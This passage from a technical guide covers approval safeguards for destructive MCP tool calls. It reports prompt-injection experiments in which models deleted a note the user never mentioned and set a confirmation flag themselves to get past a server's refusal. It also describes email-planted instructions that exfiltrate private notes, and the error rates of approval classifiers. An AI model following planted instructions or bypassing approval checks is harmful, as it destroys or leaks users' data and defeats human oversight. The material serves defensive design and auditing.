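3. **Check the client's capabilities on every request.** If the client supports forms, return `input_required` with a signed `requestState` that covers the user, the tool, the arguments and an expiry time. For actions that must happen only once, such as a payment, also store an identifier for each state and refuse to use it twice. A signature and an expiry time cannot prevent a second use within the time limit.

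4. **Act only on a clear yes.** Verify the state before reading the answer. If the user declines or cancels, return a `complete` result that explains why nothing happened. An error result might encourage the model to correct its arguments and try again. If the answer is missing, the specification recommends asking again, but limit the number of rounds and refuse after that.

5. **Choose what to do if the host cannot relay the question.** The tool can refuse, send the user to an approval page, or return a preview without acting, as Yao and colleagues suggest. A preview from the notebook server might contain this text:

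   ```text
   Nothing deleted. 412 notes match "older than 2024".
   This application cannot show a confirmation question.
   To delete them, open the notebook and use Select > Delete.
   ```

A preview is more useful than a bare refusal because the user learns what the call would have done and can do it by hand. The preview must not include a token or argument that would let the model complete the deletion, since it would then act as a flag that the model can set itself.

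6. **Let the operator, and never the model, relax the rule.** An operator who has checked that the host prompts can reasonably turn off the server's question to avoid double prompts. Make this a setting that is off by default. Harness lets an individual session make its approval threshold stricter but not looser, which is a good rule to copy.

7. **Test the paths on which nobody says yes.** Use one client that doesn't declare elicitation, and another that declines, cancels, lets the state expire and repeats the call with a different title. The note should still be there after every test.

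## Testing whether a person is asked when host and server are combined

A server author can test a tool with a few clients but doesn't know which host a user will connect it to. The same deletion may wait for a person's decision in one host and run immediately in another. An auditor has to look at the tool and the host together to find out which will happen.

### The test

Yao and colleagues give a checklist of rules for deciding whether a person is asked about a destructive call. It applies to any pair of host and tool, under whatever settings the host will run with.

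1. **Does the host prompt the user before it forwards this call?** If it does, a person decides. The answer can differ between tools on the same host, since VS Code skips tools marked read-only and Codex CLI exempts some tools because of their annotations.

2. **If the host doesn't prompt, does the server ask the user?** A server with its own approval web page can ask on any host. A server that uses elicitation needs the host's help, so go on to the next question. If the server does neither, the call runs unapproved. A flag that the model can set doesn't count as asking.

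3. **Does the host display the server's question?** If it does, a person decides. The host declares support for elicitation in the metadata of each request, so an auditor can look for the declaration in recorded traffic. It is worth checking the screen too, because a host's code can answer the question without showing it to anyone.

4. **If the host doesn't display the question, does the server refuse or run the call?** If it refuses, nothing happens to the data. If it runs the call, or accepts a flag from the model instead, the call is unapproved.

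Two of these questions concern the host. The answers divide 40 of the 41 open-source hosts into four groups under default settings:

| | Displays servers' questions | Doesn't display them |
|---|---|---|
| **Prompts before MCP calls** | Codex CLI, VS Code | Continue, Crush, Gemini CLI, Jan, Kimi Code CLI, Zed |
| **No approval step** | Cherry Studio, fast-agent, Goose, Hugging Face chat-ui, opencode, Open WebUI | 11 applications and 15 SDKs, including Cline, LibreChat, n8n and the OpenAI Agents SDK |

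The remaining host is Qwen Code, where a classifier decides. It doesn't display servers' questions either.

Six of the 15 SDKs in the lower-right cell can display questions if the developer supplies a function to handle them. These are Google ADK, the LangChain MCP adapters, Mastra, mcp-use, Pydantic AI and the Vercel AI SDK. Someone auditing a product built on one of them should test the finished product, because the SDK's defaults don't determine whether a person is asked.

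### A tool that drops a database

Yao and colleagues give the example of a database server in the official registry with a tool that deletes an entire database. The tool asks the user to confirm through elicitation, but if the host doesn't support elicitation, it goes ahead without asking. The outcome depends on the host:

| Host | Host prompts? | Host displays the server's question? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
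| VS Code | Yes | Yes | The user answers two questions |
| Crush, with a user present | Yes | No | The user answers the host's question |
| Goose | No | Yes | The user answers the server's question |
| Cline | No | No | The database is gone, and nobody answered anything |
| Crush, in a non-interactive run | No | No | The same as Cline |

In Crush, the user can cancel the call in the host's dialog. If the user approves it, the server detects that it can't request its own confirmation and deletes the database. This outcome is reasonable because a person made the decision, but the server's confirmation code played no part in it.

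On Cline, the call goes straight to the server, which again can't request confirmation and deletes the database. Neither program has malfunctioned. The server's developer wrote a confirmation step, and a user who read about it in the documentation could reasonably expect it to appear. LibreChat, the OpenAI Agents SDK and Semantic Kernel produce the same result by default.

The last row shows why the test has to cover each way of running a host. Crush approves calls automatically when no user is present, so a developer who is used to seeing its approval dialog could still lose a database in an overnight job.

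If the author changed the tool to refuse when it can't ask the user, the database would survive on Cline. But the tool would also refuse on Crush, even after the user had approved the call there. The MCP specification defines an error, `MissingRequiredClientCapability` (code -32021), whose name fits such a refusal. A server might also refuse in an ordinary text result, so a tester should check whether the data still exists instead of relying on the form of the reply.

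### The result for all pairs

Yao and colleagues applied these rules to 269 destructive tools and 41 hosts, which makes 11,029 pairs. Every host has the same weight.

| What happens by default | 25 applications | All 41 hosts |
|---|---|---|
| The host prompts | 31.9% | 19.5% |
| The server asks through elicitation | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| The server asks through its own channel | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| The server refuses | 0.4% | 0.6% |
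| A classifier decides | 3.9% | 2.4% |
| **The call runs with no enforced approval** | **60.7%** | **74.9%** |

The bottom row depends almost entirely on how many hosts have no approval step. Sixteen of the 25 hosts (64.0%) have none. If no server ever asked the user or refused, every destructive tool would run unapproved on those 16, and the unapproved share would also be 64.0%. Servers ask or refuse in only 3.3% of pairs, which lowers the share to 60.7%.

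Of the 41 hosts, 32, or 78.0%, have no approval step. Subtracting the 3.2% of pairs in which the server asks or refuses leaves 74.8%, which matches the reported figure within rounding. Although that figure covers thousands of combinations, it is therefore close to the share of hosts with no approval step, with a small correction for servers.

Adding seven closed-source applications lowers the figure to 47.5% by the same arithmetic. The servers behave as before, but 16 of 32 applications now lack an approval step instead of 16 of 25.

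The choice of hosts could change the figure much more than that. A study limited to the 11 applications that run in a terminal or code editor would report an unapproved share of at most about 27%, and the corresponding figure for the other 14 would be about 93%. Someone who wants to know their own risk will learn more from the table of host groups than from the average.

When Yao and colleagues added the destructive tools that their automated search had missed, the unapproved share for all hosts rose from 74.9% to 77.3%. The share could hardly rise further, because 78.0% of hosts have no approval step. None of the missed tools in their check required a person's answer before running.

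### Runs with a real server and real hosts

The shares come from reading code. For the live runs on seven hosts, Yao and colleagues built three versions of their notebook server. The first only annotates its deletion tool as destructive, the second requires the user's answer through elicitation and otherwise refuses, and the third requires a flag that the model can set. They read the outcome of each run from the server's log.

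| Host | Annotation only | Elicitation, fails closed | Model-settable flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| opencode, OpenAI Agents SDK, LangChain MCP adapters, mcp-use | Deleted the note | Server refused | Model set the flag |
| fast-agent | Deleted the note | Displayed the question, note kept | Model set the flag |
| Codex CLI, no user present | Host refused | Host refused | Host refused |

In the first two rows, neither the annotation nor the flag led to a question for the user. Only the version that fails closed did better, and on four of those five hosts it did so by refusing a deletion the user had requested. Crush was run with a user present and showed its approval dialog as expected.

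One result didn't match the code the researchers had read. That version of opencode could display servers' questions, but the release they ran, 1.19.5, could not. For a server that fails open, this difference determines whether the user sees a question. Auditors should therefore check the release that people have installed, and check again after an upgrade.

### The injection experiment

In the runs above, the user wanted the deletion. In the injection experiment, Yao and colleagues counted how often the agent also deleted a second note that the user had never mentioned. They tested five low-cost models on four SDKs (the OpenAI Agents SDK, the LangChain MCP adapters, mcp-use and fast-agent), all without an approval step. Each model completed 240 runs, with five repetitions for every combination of the four SDKs, three conditions and four planted texts.

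| Model | Runs with an unwanted deletion, of 240 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 215 | 90% |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 153 | 64% |
| Mistral Small 2603 | 101 | 42% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 10 | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0 | 0% |

The first four models made 479 unwanted deletions in 960 runs. The number per SDK varied little, from 105 to 126, but the choice of model made a large difference, as might be expected when nothing outside the model can stop a call.

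On the server that only annotates its tool, all 180 attempts at the unwanted deletion succeeded. The other two conditions used the server with a flag, where 299 of 344 attempts succeeded because the model set the flag itself. In one of these conditions, the model could learn about the flag only from the server's tool definition and refusal message, and 127 of 169 attempts still succeeded.

The flag had some effect in that condition. The four models made 127 unwanted deletions in 320 runs, compared with 180 in 320 on the server without a flag. Some models gave up when the server refused the first call. But a server author can't know which model will be calling, and Qwen3.7-Flash set the flag in 51 of its 52 attempts.

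Resisting planted instructions and waiting for confirmation are evidently separate abilities. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash never attempted the unwanted deletion, but when the user had requested a deletion, it usually set the flag on its first call. The flag would therefore give little protection if that model misread a request.

The overall rate of about 50% is not a forecast for real attacks, because all the runs used the same four planted texts and none of the five models is among the strongest available. The experiment is much better evidence for the narrower point that a host without an approval step leaves the outcome to the model, and that models differ enormously.

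### Three changes to the defaults and their costs

Yao and colleagues calculated what would happen if every host or every server changed its default. The percentages below are for the 25 applications, with those for all 41 hosts in brackets.

| Default | Destructive tool runs unapproved | Server refuses because the host can't relay its question | User gets a question about a harmless tool |
|---|---|---|---|
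| Current | 60.7% (74.9%) | 0.7% (0.8%) | 32.5% (19.9%) |
| Every host displays servers' questions | 56.7% (69.1%) | 0% (0%) | 35.2% (23.7%) |
| Every host prompts unless the tool has a safe annotation | 5.4% (5.4%) | 0.7% (0.8%) | 82.6% (82.4%) |
| Every destructive tool fails closed | 0% (0%) | 71.0% (79.4%) | 32.5% (19.9%) |

The middle column includes refusals that come after the user approves the call in the host, so its current values are slightly higher than the refusal values in the earlier table.

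Displaying servers' questions removes all the refusals and adds few questions about harmless tools. But it helps only when a server sends a question, which, judging from the figures, happens for roughly one in nine of the flagged destructive tools. In the 16 applications without an approval step, the others would still run without anyone being asked.

If every host prompts unless a tool has a safe annotation, the unapproved share is the same for applications as for all hosts. It comes from destructive tools that their servers mark as read-only or non-destructive. Including the tools that the automated search missed, the share is at least 10.6% across all hosts. The true figure could be higher because the search never extracted the definitions of some of the missed tools. The calculation treats these tools as unannotated, so hosts would prompt for them, but some may have a safe annotation.

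This rule also increases the number of prompts. For applications, the share of pairs in which the user is asked about the sample's harmless tools rises from 32.5% to 82.6%. The search picked out these tools as potentially destructive, but they turned out not to be. The figure therefore doesn't cover ordinary tools for listing or reading, which would also trigger prompts if their servers don't annotate them. The median server in Afsar's random draw offered eight tools, and the rule would require approval for all eight if the server annotated none.

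A stricter rule would skip the prompt only for read-only tools, as Codex does in `writes` mode. The researchers also suggest this rule but do not estimate how many prompts it would add.

Failing closed would mean that every destructive tool without its own approval channel refused to run until the user answered through elicitation. No pair would then be unapproved. But 18 of the 25 applications (72%) don't display servers' questions by default, so nearly all destructive tools would stop working on them. This accounts for the 71.0%.

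The refusals would also affect people whose hosts already ask for their approval. Six applications, including Crush and Zed, prompt the user but don't display servers' questions. They account for the 14.4% of all pairs in which a server would block a call the user has approved. Among only the pairs with the 25 applications, the share would be about 24%.

If hosts also displayed servers' questions, the refusals would disappear and a person would decide on every destructive call. That would require changes to both hosts and servers, and users of hosts with their own prompts would answer two questions for one deletion. Changing only the hosts' approval rule is more practical because it achieves most of the same result with changes to a few dozen widely used programs, while the study drew its server sample from 17,554 repositories.

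### Limits of the study

The study gives every pair equal weight, however much people use the tool or the host, so 60.7% is not the share of destructive calls that run without approval. That share could be lower because some of the most widely used products have a prompt or a classifier. It could also be higher because many users click "always allow" or turn prompts off. The study also counts a prompt as approval whether or not anyone reads it.

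The host sample is hand-picked, and the language models that did most of the labelling sometimes classed reversible actions as destructive. These labelling errors hardly affect the 60.7%, because the number of hosts without an approval step stays the same whichever tools are in the sample. They affect the 5.4% more. For example, if a server correctly marks a tool for renaming projects as non-destructive but the models label it destructive, the tool counts as unapproved.

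For closed-source products, the researchers had to rely on documentation, which may not match what a user sees. In the Cursor forum thread *Execute_sql not showing SQL code for review*, a user complained that the approval prompt no longer showed the database query. A reply confirmed that a recent change had mistakenly removed MCP call arguments from the prompt. Until Cursor fixed this, users could approve or skip a query but couldn't read it in the prompt. Someone testing from documentation would still record that the host requests approval.

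The study is also a recent preprint by five independent researchers. Earlier work measured either hosts or servers, so there is no other study of the combination to compare it with. Others can check the findings about hosts fairly easily, because the researchers list the exact version of the code they read for each of the 41 hosts.

Finally, the study measures how often a loss could happen without a human decision, not how often one does. Reported losses don't always involve MCP. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* describes how a coding agent at the software company PocketOS deleted a database and its backups. The agent ran into a credential problem while working in Cursor. It then deleted the storage volume with a single API request to the cloud provider, using an access token that had broader permissions than intended. Techzine mentions no MCP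 server. The test in this section covers only MCP calls, so a host-server pair can pass it even if the same agent can still delete the same data by another route.

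## Keeping approval prompts few and clear enough to judge

A host can ask for approval without getting a real decision. A user who has already approved forty calls may click without reading. Another may read the prompt but not understand which notes the call will delete. Someone who previously clicked "always allow" won't see a prompt.

### How often users approve by habit

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts. Its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the rate at 93%. The 97% rate is weaker evidence that users approve out of habit than it looks, because most prompts probably concern harmless commands, and a careful reader would approve nearly all of those too.

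Anthropic commissioned a more informative experiment. A research vendor paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor changed the text of one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

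The testers weren't risking their own code or data, so people may be more careful with their own notebooks. Some of the decline could also come from testers who click quickly and so see more prompts. Anthropic also used the results to justify a change to its product. But users would have to be several times more careful in real work for prompts to be a dependable safeguard.

Many users also avoid the prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) questioned 16 people before a study of MCP approvals. Only three said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them.

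Older research on browsers is more encouraging. In 2013, Akhawe and Felt, in *Alice in Warningland*, analysed over 25 million security warnings in Firefox and Chrome. Users continued past only a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's. They continued past a third of warnings about a site's encryption in Firefox but 70% in Chrome, according to Dark Reading's *Chrome Users More Likely To Ignore Security Warnings*. Warnings can therefore work, though their effectiveness varies greatly between products. Akhawe and Felt also advised designers to limit the number of warnings, according to CRN's *Google Chrome Users May Suffer From Attack Warning Fatigue*.

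A browser shows a malware warning only when something about the page is suspicious. But when a host prompts before every call, most of the prompts are for harmless calls, so users learn that "approve" is nearly always the right answer.

### What a prompt should show

A prompt that says only "Allow `delete_note`?" looks the same for "old draft" as for "tax records 2025", the deletion planted in the injection experiment. Showing the tool's inputs, as the specification's tools page recommends, lets the user tell them apart. A useful prompt for the planted deletion would contain the following:

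| Part | Example | Where the host gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Server | `notes.example.com` | Its own connection settings |
| Tool | `delete_note` | The server's tool list |
| Arguments | title: "tax records 2025" | The call it is about to send |
| Expected effect | Permanently deletes one note and its 3 attachments | A preview from the server, if there is one |
| User's request | "List my notes and delete 'old draft'" | The conversation |

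The last row follows *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), which recommends repeating the user's restrictions word for word. Users then don't have to remember what they asked for earlier and can easily see the mismatch between the two titles.

The expected effect of an action is the hardest part of an approval prompt to supply. In an example from the Model Context Protocol maintainers, the host lists the files it is about to delete. A host can do this when the arguments name each file, but it can't turn "older than 2024" into a list of notes without the server's help. If the host has no preview, it should say that the effect is unknown, because a guess from the model would look as authoritative as a count from the database.

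The effect of a call sometimes depends on earlier calls. Suppose the user has forbidden sharing the tax records, and the model copies them into a note called "summary" and then tries to email the note. The prompt for the email would show a harmless title. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* recommends that the prompt state the combined consequence, in this case that the email contains text from the tax records, and link to the earlier steps so the user can check.

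A model that has misread the task will explain its mistake confidently, so hosts need to be careful with its explanation in approval prompts. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends putting the host's warning first, in its own labelled row, and the agent's explanation after it. That may not be enough. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested a simulated approver that followed the agent's explanation whenever one was visible. Showing reliable details next to the explanation did not protect this approver, but removing the explanation did. Real people won't all behave like this, but for an irreversible call the host loses little by leaving the explanation out.

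The ways users can answer a prompt matter too. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* suggests that a notification on a locked phone should allow only a refusal, and that stopping the agent should withdraw any open requests. Some hosts let users edit the arguments before approving, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). A user who spots the wrong title could then correct it in the prompt.

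### Whether the approved call is the one that runs

A clear prompt doesn't protect the user if the host carries out a different action from the one described. This can happen when the agent writes the description that the user approves. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) proposes placing a separate component between the agent and the outside world. The component reads the actual action, writes the prompt from it, and shows the prompt where the agent can neither change nor answer it. When the user approves, the component stores a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact action. It then runs only actions whose hash matches.

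Weng built the parts that analyse the action, write the description and compare the hashes. In a small test, the prototype refused all three actions that differed from the approved ones. Weng assumed the rest, including the interception of every action and the protected display, and did not test whether people understand the prompts.

The larger tests covered shell commands. On 1,330 commands from a public catalogue of ways to abuse ordinary programs, the prototype flagged 90.0% and let the rest pass silently. But it identified a specific danger in only 405 (about 30%). For another 792, it reported only that it could not inspect the command. On 28,798 examples of normal use, it prompted for 95.9% and marked 87.0% as uninspectable.

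These results reflect a trade-off in how many programs the prototype trusts. Trusting more of them would reduce the prompts but let more abuse through. Judging from Anthropic's experiment, few people would still be reading the prompts after the first fifty.

An MCP host has an easier task in one respect, because a tool call is already a structured message with a name and arguments that the host can display and hash without decoding. The host should write the prompt from the same message it will send, and ask again if the arguments change after approval. But it can't see what the server's code will do with that message, so matching hashes can't verify the call's effect.

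The effect can also change while the user is deciding. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* uses the term "stale consent" for an approved call that no longer does what the user expected. For example, a user might approve deleting notes "older than 2024" when 12 match, just before another program imports 400 old notes. The same call now deletes 412 notes. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes a system called EffectMatch that limits each approval to one execution and cancels the approval if the relevant data changes. If someone approves an invoice and the company then blocks the vendor, the payment doesn't go ahead. In MCP, the server has to check for changes like these, because the host can't see the underlying data.

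### Four ways to ask less often

If a host can rely on the annotations that mark tools as read-only, it can skip approval for those tools, which removes the prompts that give users least to decide. A host can also decide when to ask based on where the agent is making changes. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for scientific computing where agents edit files in the user's own workflow and data directories without asking. Changes elsewhere in the home directory need approval, partly because they could alter the agent's own permissions. Submitting a workflow always needs approval.

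A session approval, such as the one OpenAI offers in Codex, limits how long the approval lasts but not necessarily what it covers. Li and colleagues built a tool, ConLeash, that limits the scope instead. It classifies each MCP call by what the call reads, where the output goes, how sensitive the data is and what the call changes. If the user allows searches in one folder, later searches there run without a prompt, but a search of another folder triggers a new prompt.

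The researchers replayed 50 real sessions from six developers. Of the 1,435 tool calls in these sessions, 291 went beyond what the user had approved. "Always allow" caught none of them, Claude Code's auto mode caught six, and ConLeash caught 278 (95.5%). The comparison favours ConLeash because the researchers labelled the calls using its own definition of a boundary. As they acknowledge, auto mode looks for dangerous actions, and many of the 291 calls may have been harmless.

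The user study is small but promising. ConLeash let 41.9% of calls run under earlier approvals, and 15 of the 16 participants preferred it to ordinary buttons. They also chose lasting approvals more often (46.3% of decisions, against 13.3%), though the limited scope of each approval reduces the risk. The main drawback is speed, because ConLeash uses a language model to classify calls, which takes 4.69 seconds per call unless the results are cached.

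**Approving a plan.** Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. People evidently think harder about plans, though they may reject one because they prefer a different approach, not because they noticed a danger. A plan also can't account for what the agent reads later. In the injection experiment, the agent received the planted instruction when it listed the notes, after a user would have approved the plan. So one approval is enough only if the host checks each later call against the plan and asks the user about anything the plan didn't include.

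Letting a classifier decide removes the most prompts. OpenAI reports that Codex sessions using its Auto-review classifier stop for human approval about 200 times less often than sessions with manual approval.

### How accurate the classifiers are

Auto mode's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' output. In the injection experiment, it would receive a request to delete "old draft" and a call to delete "tax records 2025", without the text that caused that call, so the mismatch should be fairly easy to detect. A request to "tidy my notes" would be harder to check, because it is unclear whether tidying includes deleting.

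Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it.

The table collects the published error rates. Vaughan (2026), in *When Policies Change Probabilities*, lists the rates OpenAI published for Auto-review. The figure for ambiguous tasks comes from an independent study, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, as reported in Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*.

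| Classifier | Test | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 52 real actions beyond what the user wanted | 17% | |
| Claude Code | 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 5.7% | |
| Claude Code | 10,000 real calls by Anthropic staff | | 0.4% |
| Claude Code | The commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% | |
| Claude Code | Attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% | |
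| Claude Code | 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios | 81% | |
| Codex | Actions beyond what the user wanted | 9.7% | |
| Codex | Prompt injection | 0.7% | |
| Codex | Real requests to leave the sandbox | | At most 0.9% |

The 17% is based on only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The 81% comes from tasks where the user's goal was clear but the limits on what was allowed were not, so it doesn't describe ordinary work. Part of the 81% comes from file edits inside the project, which auto mode allows without running the classifier. Calls to outside tools do go through the classifier, so that gap shouldn't affect `delete_note` on an MCP server.

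Needless stops look rare, but OpenAI measured them on actions that users had approved. If those users approved actions out of habit, some of the stops counted as needless may have been correct.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 injection scenarios, ten times each, through a set of MCP browser tools. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded without the classifier, so the result is little evidence of how well the classifier works. For GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, Auto-review reduced the attack success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%, a much smaller improvement than a 0.7% miss rate might suggest. Part of the difference may be because Auto-review examines only requests to leave the sandbox. OpenAI has since released a new version.

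A classifier's advantage over a human reviewer depends on how careful that reviewer is. In the study with 1,053 testers, the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while the testers blocked only six that it allowed. But Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems. Users can set ask rules for a few destructive tools and leave only routine calls to the classifier.

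### Fewer prompts or better labels

The evidence on habit considerably supports the developers who treat confirmations as friction and rely on isolation. If an agent works on a disposable copy, a prompt that people approve 97% of the time takes attention and prevents little. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. The argument doesn't apply to a remote notebook, because the isolation doesn't cover it.

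Organisations that deploy MCP tend to want more annotations than the protocol offers. They may be responsible for data that the person clicking "approve" doesn't own, and a policy such as "ask before private data leaves the company" needs labels that the protocol's four hints don't provide. Some also want to keep their approval prompts. The developers of PegasusAI Studio, for example, have not yet allowed any class of action to run on its highest setting, where the agent never asks for approval.

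Better labels could also reduce prompts, since a host could more confidently skip them for calls it knows are harmless. If every host prompted for all tools without a safe annotation, a policy Yao and colleagues considered, prompts for harmless tools would rise steeply unless those tools were accurately labelled. An organisation that keeps its prompts can check whether staff read them by repeating the vendor's test, occasionally showing a prompt for a plainly wrong deletion that will never run and recording how many people approve it.

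## Limiting damage without relying on hints or prompts

Suppose a notebook server marks its `search_notes` tool as read-only, but the tool deletes every note it finds. A careful user who reads the prompt sees a reasonable search, approves it and loses those notes. Yao and colleagues assumed that servers were honest, so their figures don't cover this kind of loss.

Servers that describe their tools accurately can also cause harm in combination. Suppose a user connects a mail server and the notebook server, then asks for a summary of today's emails. One email, from a stranger, contains instructions for the model to find the note "tax records 2025" and send it to an outside address. The tools that search the mail, read the note and send the reply all work as described, and none deletes anything. If the user once clicked "always allow" for sending email, the tax records are sent without a prompt.

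### Three conditions for data theft

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) identifies three conditions that together allow this kind of theft: the agent can read private data, it reads content that an attacker could have written, and it can communicate with the outside. The attacker plants an instruction in the content, and the model follows it, fetching the data and sending it to the attacker. Removing any one of the three conditions prevents the theft.

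| Tool | Reads private data | Reads text by outsiders | Can send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_note` | Yes | Only if outsiders' text gets into the notebook | No |
| `search_emails` | Yes | Yes | No |
| `web_search` | No | Yes | Yes, in the search terms |
| `send_email` | No | No | Yes |

No single tool in the table meets all three conditions, but `read_note` and `web_search` do together. Users routinely combine tools from several servers, so the Model Context Protocol maintainers treat the risk as a property of the session. The notebook server's developer can't know whether a user will also connect a web search, and an annotation on `read_note` can't reflect that.

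Tools that could serve as a step in such a theft are common. In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) examined 12,230 tools on 1,360 public servers and judged that 8.7% of the tools and 27.2% of the servers could be used this way. These figures don't measure how often thefts happen.

A single server can also meet all three conditions. Willison describes an attack on GitHub's MCP server, which could read public issues that anyone may write, read private repositories, and open pull requests that exposed the private data. In *Scaling GitHub for your Agents*, Morrow (2026), who leads the server's development, accepted the demonstration as valid.

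### Six controls and who operates them

| Control | Who operates it | Stops | Doesn't stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow access token | Whoever grants the token, and the service that checks it | A deletion with a token that only allows reading | A leak of notes that the token may read |
| Tool list that varies with permissions | The server's operator | The model choosing a tool that the user may not use | A mistaken call to a tool that the user may use |
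| Read-only mode | The server's author provides it, and a user or administrator turns it on | Changes made through that server | Data leaving through another server |
| Sandbox for a local server | The host or the machine's administrator | The server reading files outside its folder | The server deleting notes inside its folder |
| Network limits | Whoever runs the machine or network | Data going to an unknown address | Data leaving through a permitted service |
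| Recoverable deletion | The operator of the underlying service | The permanent loss of a deleted note | The leak of a note |

The tool list and the read-only mode run inside the server, so they protect against a mistaken or manipulated model but not against a server that misrepresents what it does. The other four measures can also limit such a server if someone other than the server's operator runs them.

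### Access tokens and tool lists

An access token is a credential that a client sends with its requests, and its scopes define what it permits. Suppose the user has granted the notebook's client only `notes:read`, and the model calls `delete_note`. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the server should refuse with a response like this, shortened here:

```http
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
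WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
                         scope="notes:delete"
```

A client that acts for a user should then request a new token with the missing scope, which the user can grant or refuse. Granting it is broader than approving one deletion, because the new token can cover every note until it expires. The client should also keep the scopes it already had, so permissions can accumulate during a long task. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) lists keeping earlier scopes among the July revision's clarifications.

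A client's first token may grant too much access. If the server doesn't name the scopes it needs when it first asks for a token, the client should request every scope on the server's published list. The maintainers intend that list to contain only the minimum for basic use. A server author who also publishes `notes:delete` there can give every new user's agent permission to delete notes. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* lists publishing all scopes as a common mistake.

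MCP's authorisation procedure is optional and applies only to servers that clients reach over HTTP. A local server using standard input and output should take its credentials from its environment, so whoever configures it decides what those credentials allow. Morrow reports that many MCP users kept tokens in plain text where their agents could reach them, and that these tokens were often long-lived and granted too much access.

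A narrow token helps against a dishonest server only if another party checks the token. If an outside developer's server uses a notebook company's service, the company can refuse a deletion that the token doesn't cover. But the company's own server already holds the notes, so if it is dishonest, it can ignore the token's scopes. MCP requires servers to reject tokens issued for other servers, so a dishonest notebook server can't use its token at an honest calendar server.

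A server can also list only the tools that the caller's scopes permit. GitHub (2026) does this for its older "classic" tokens. With the newer fine-grained tokens, the server lists every tool, and GitHub's API rejects calls that the token doesn't allow. The API blocks forbidden calls in both cases, so the shorter list mainly reduces the number of failed calls.

Even harmless tools are worth removing if a job doesn't need them. Kearns (2026), in *MCP in production*, describes a GitHub workflow that only had to scan local file changes. In a single run, the agent called `search_repositories` 342 times, 58% of all its tool calls, although the job didn't need that tool.

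### GitHub's read-only mode

GitHub's MCP server has a read-only mode that removes every tool its developers haven't marked as read-only, even if another setting would enable it. In Classmethod's *Use GitHub MCP in Read-only mode* (2026), an engineer started the server in this mode and tried to call `create_repository`. The server replied that no such tool existed.

The filter uses `readOnlyHint`, but the server applies it to its own tools, so no host has to trust the hint. The code treats a tool with no hint as one that writes, so a forgotten annotation hides a harmless tool instead of exposing a dangerous one. A wrong `readOnlyHint: true` would still leave a tool that writes available. Classmethod therefore recommends combining read-only mode with a fine-grained token. MongoDB similarly recommends combining its own read-only mode, which is off by default, with a database user who can only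 read.

In March 2026 the Model Context Protocol maintainers reported that about 17% of users enable the read-only mode of GitHub's server. Morrow gave the same figure in April, and there doesn't seem to be a newer one. Both reports probably use the same count, since the maintainers' post credits Morrow as a contributor. Many other users presumably need to open issues or pull requests, so the figure doesn't measure how many people are careful. But Morrow also found that most users never changed the server's default settings, even though this took only a small edit to a configuration file, so an organisation that wants read-only access would do better to set it centrally.

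In the attack Willison describes, the agent leaked private data through a pull request. Read-only mode would have removed that route, although the agent could still have read the attacker's issue and the private repository. If the same session had included `send_email`, the agent could have leaked the data by email instead.

GitHub has other controls for the conditions that read-only mode leaves in place. In its lockdown mode for public repositories, the agent receives content only from people with permission to change the repository (GitHub, 2025). Tools that read a single issue or pull request return an error if its author lacks that permission. This removes most text by strangers, but not text that a trusted colleague has pasted in or that arrives through another server. GitHub also checks tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as passwords and access keys (GitHub, 2025).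 This check would probably miss the tax records, which don't look like credentials.

According to Kearns, GitHub's own automated workflows go further by giving the agent a read-only server and having a separate job with its own permissions make any changes. A gateway also controls which tools the agent can see. A manipulated agent can still propose a bad change, but it can't carry one out with its own tools.

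### Sandboxes and network limits

A local server normally runs with the same privileges as the host, so a notebook server can read the user's passwords and keys as well as the notes. The Security Best Practices page recommends that clients run such servers in a sandbox with minimal privileges and let the user grant more where necessary. For the notebook server, that could mean access to one folder and no network. The deceptive `search_notes` tool could then destroy the notes in that folder, but nothing else on the machine. It couldn't send the notes anywhere itself, although it could return text that leads the model to send them with another tool.

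A sandbox can also remove the approval prompt, as it does in VS Code. If the sandbox there lets the notebook server write to the notes folder, `delete_note` runs without approval. The administrator should make that folder read-only or keep a copy of the notes elsewhere.

The Model Context Protocol maintainers advise anyone who needs a guarantee that a tool can't leak data to use network controls or sandboxing instead of annotations. For example, a company could allow its agents to connect only to its mail provider, its notebook service and GitHub. The agents then couldn't follow a planted instruction to upload the tax records to an unknown website. This limit wouldn't have stopped the attack on GitHub's server, because the data left through GitHub itself.

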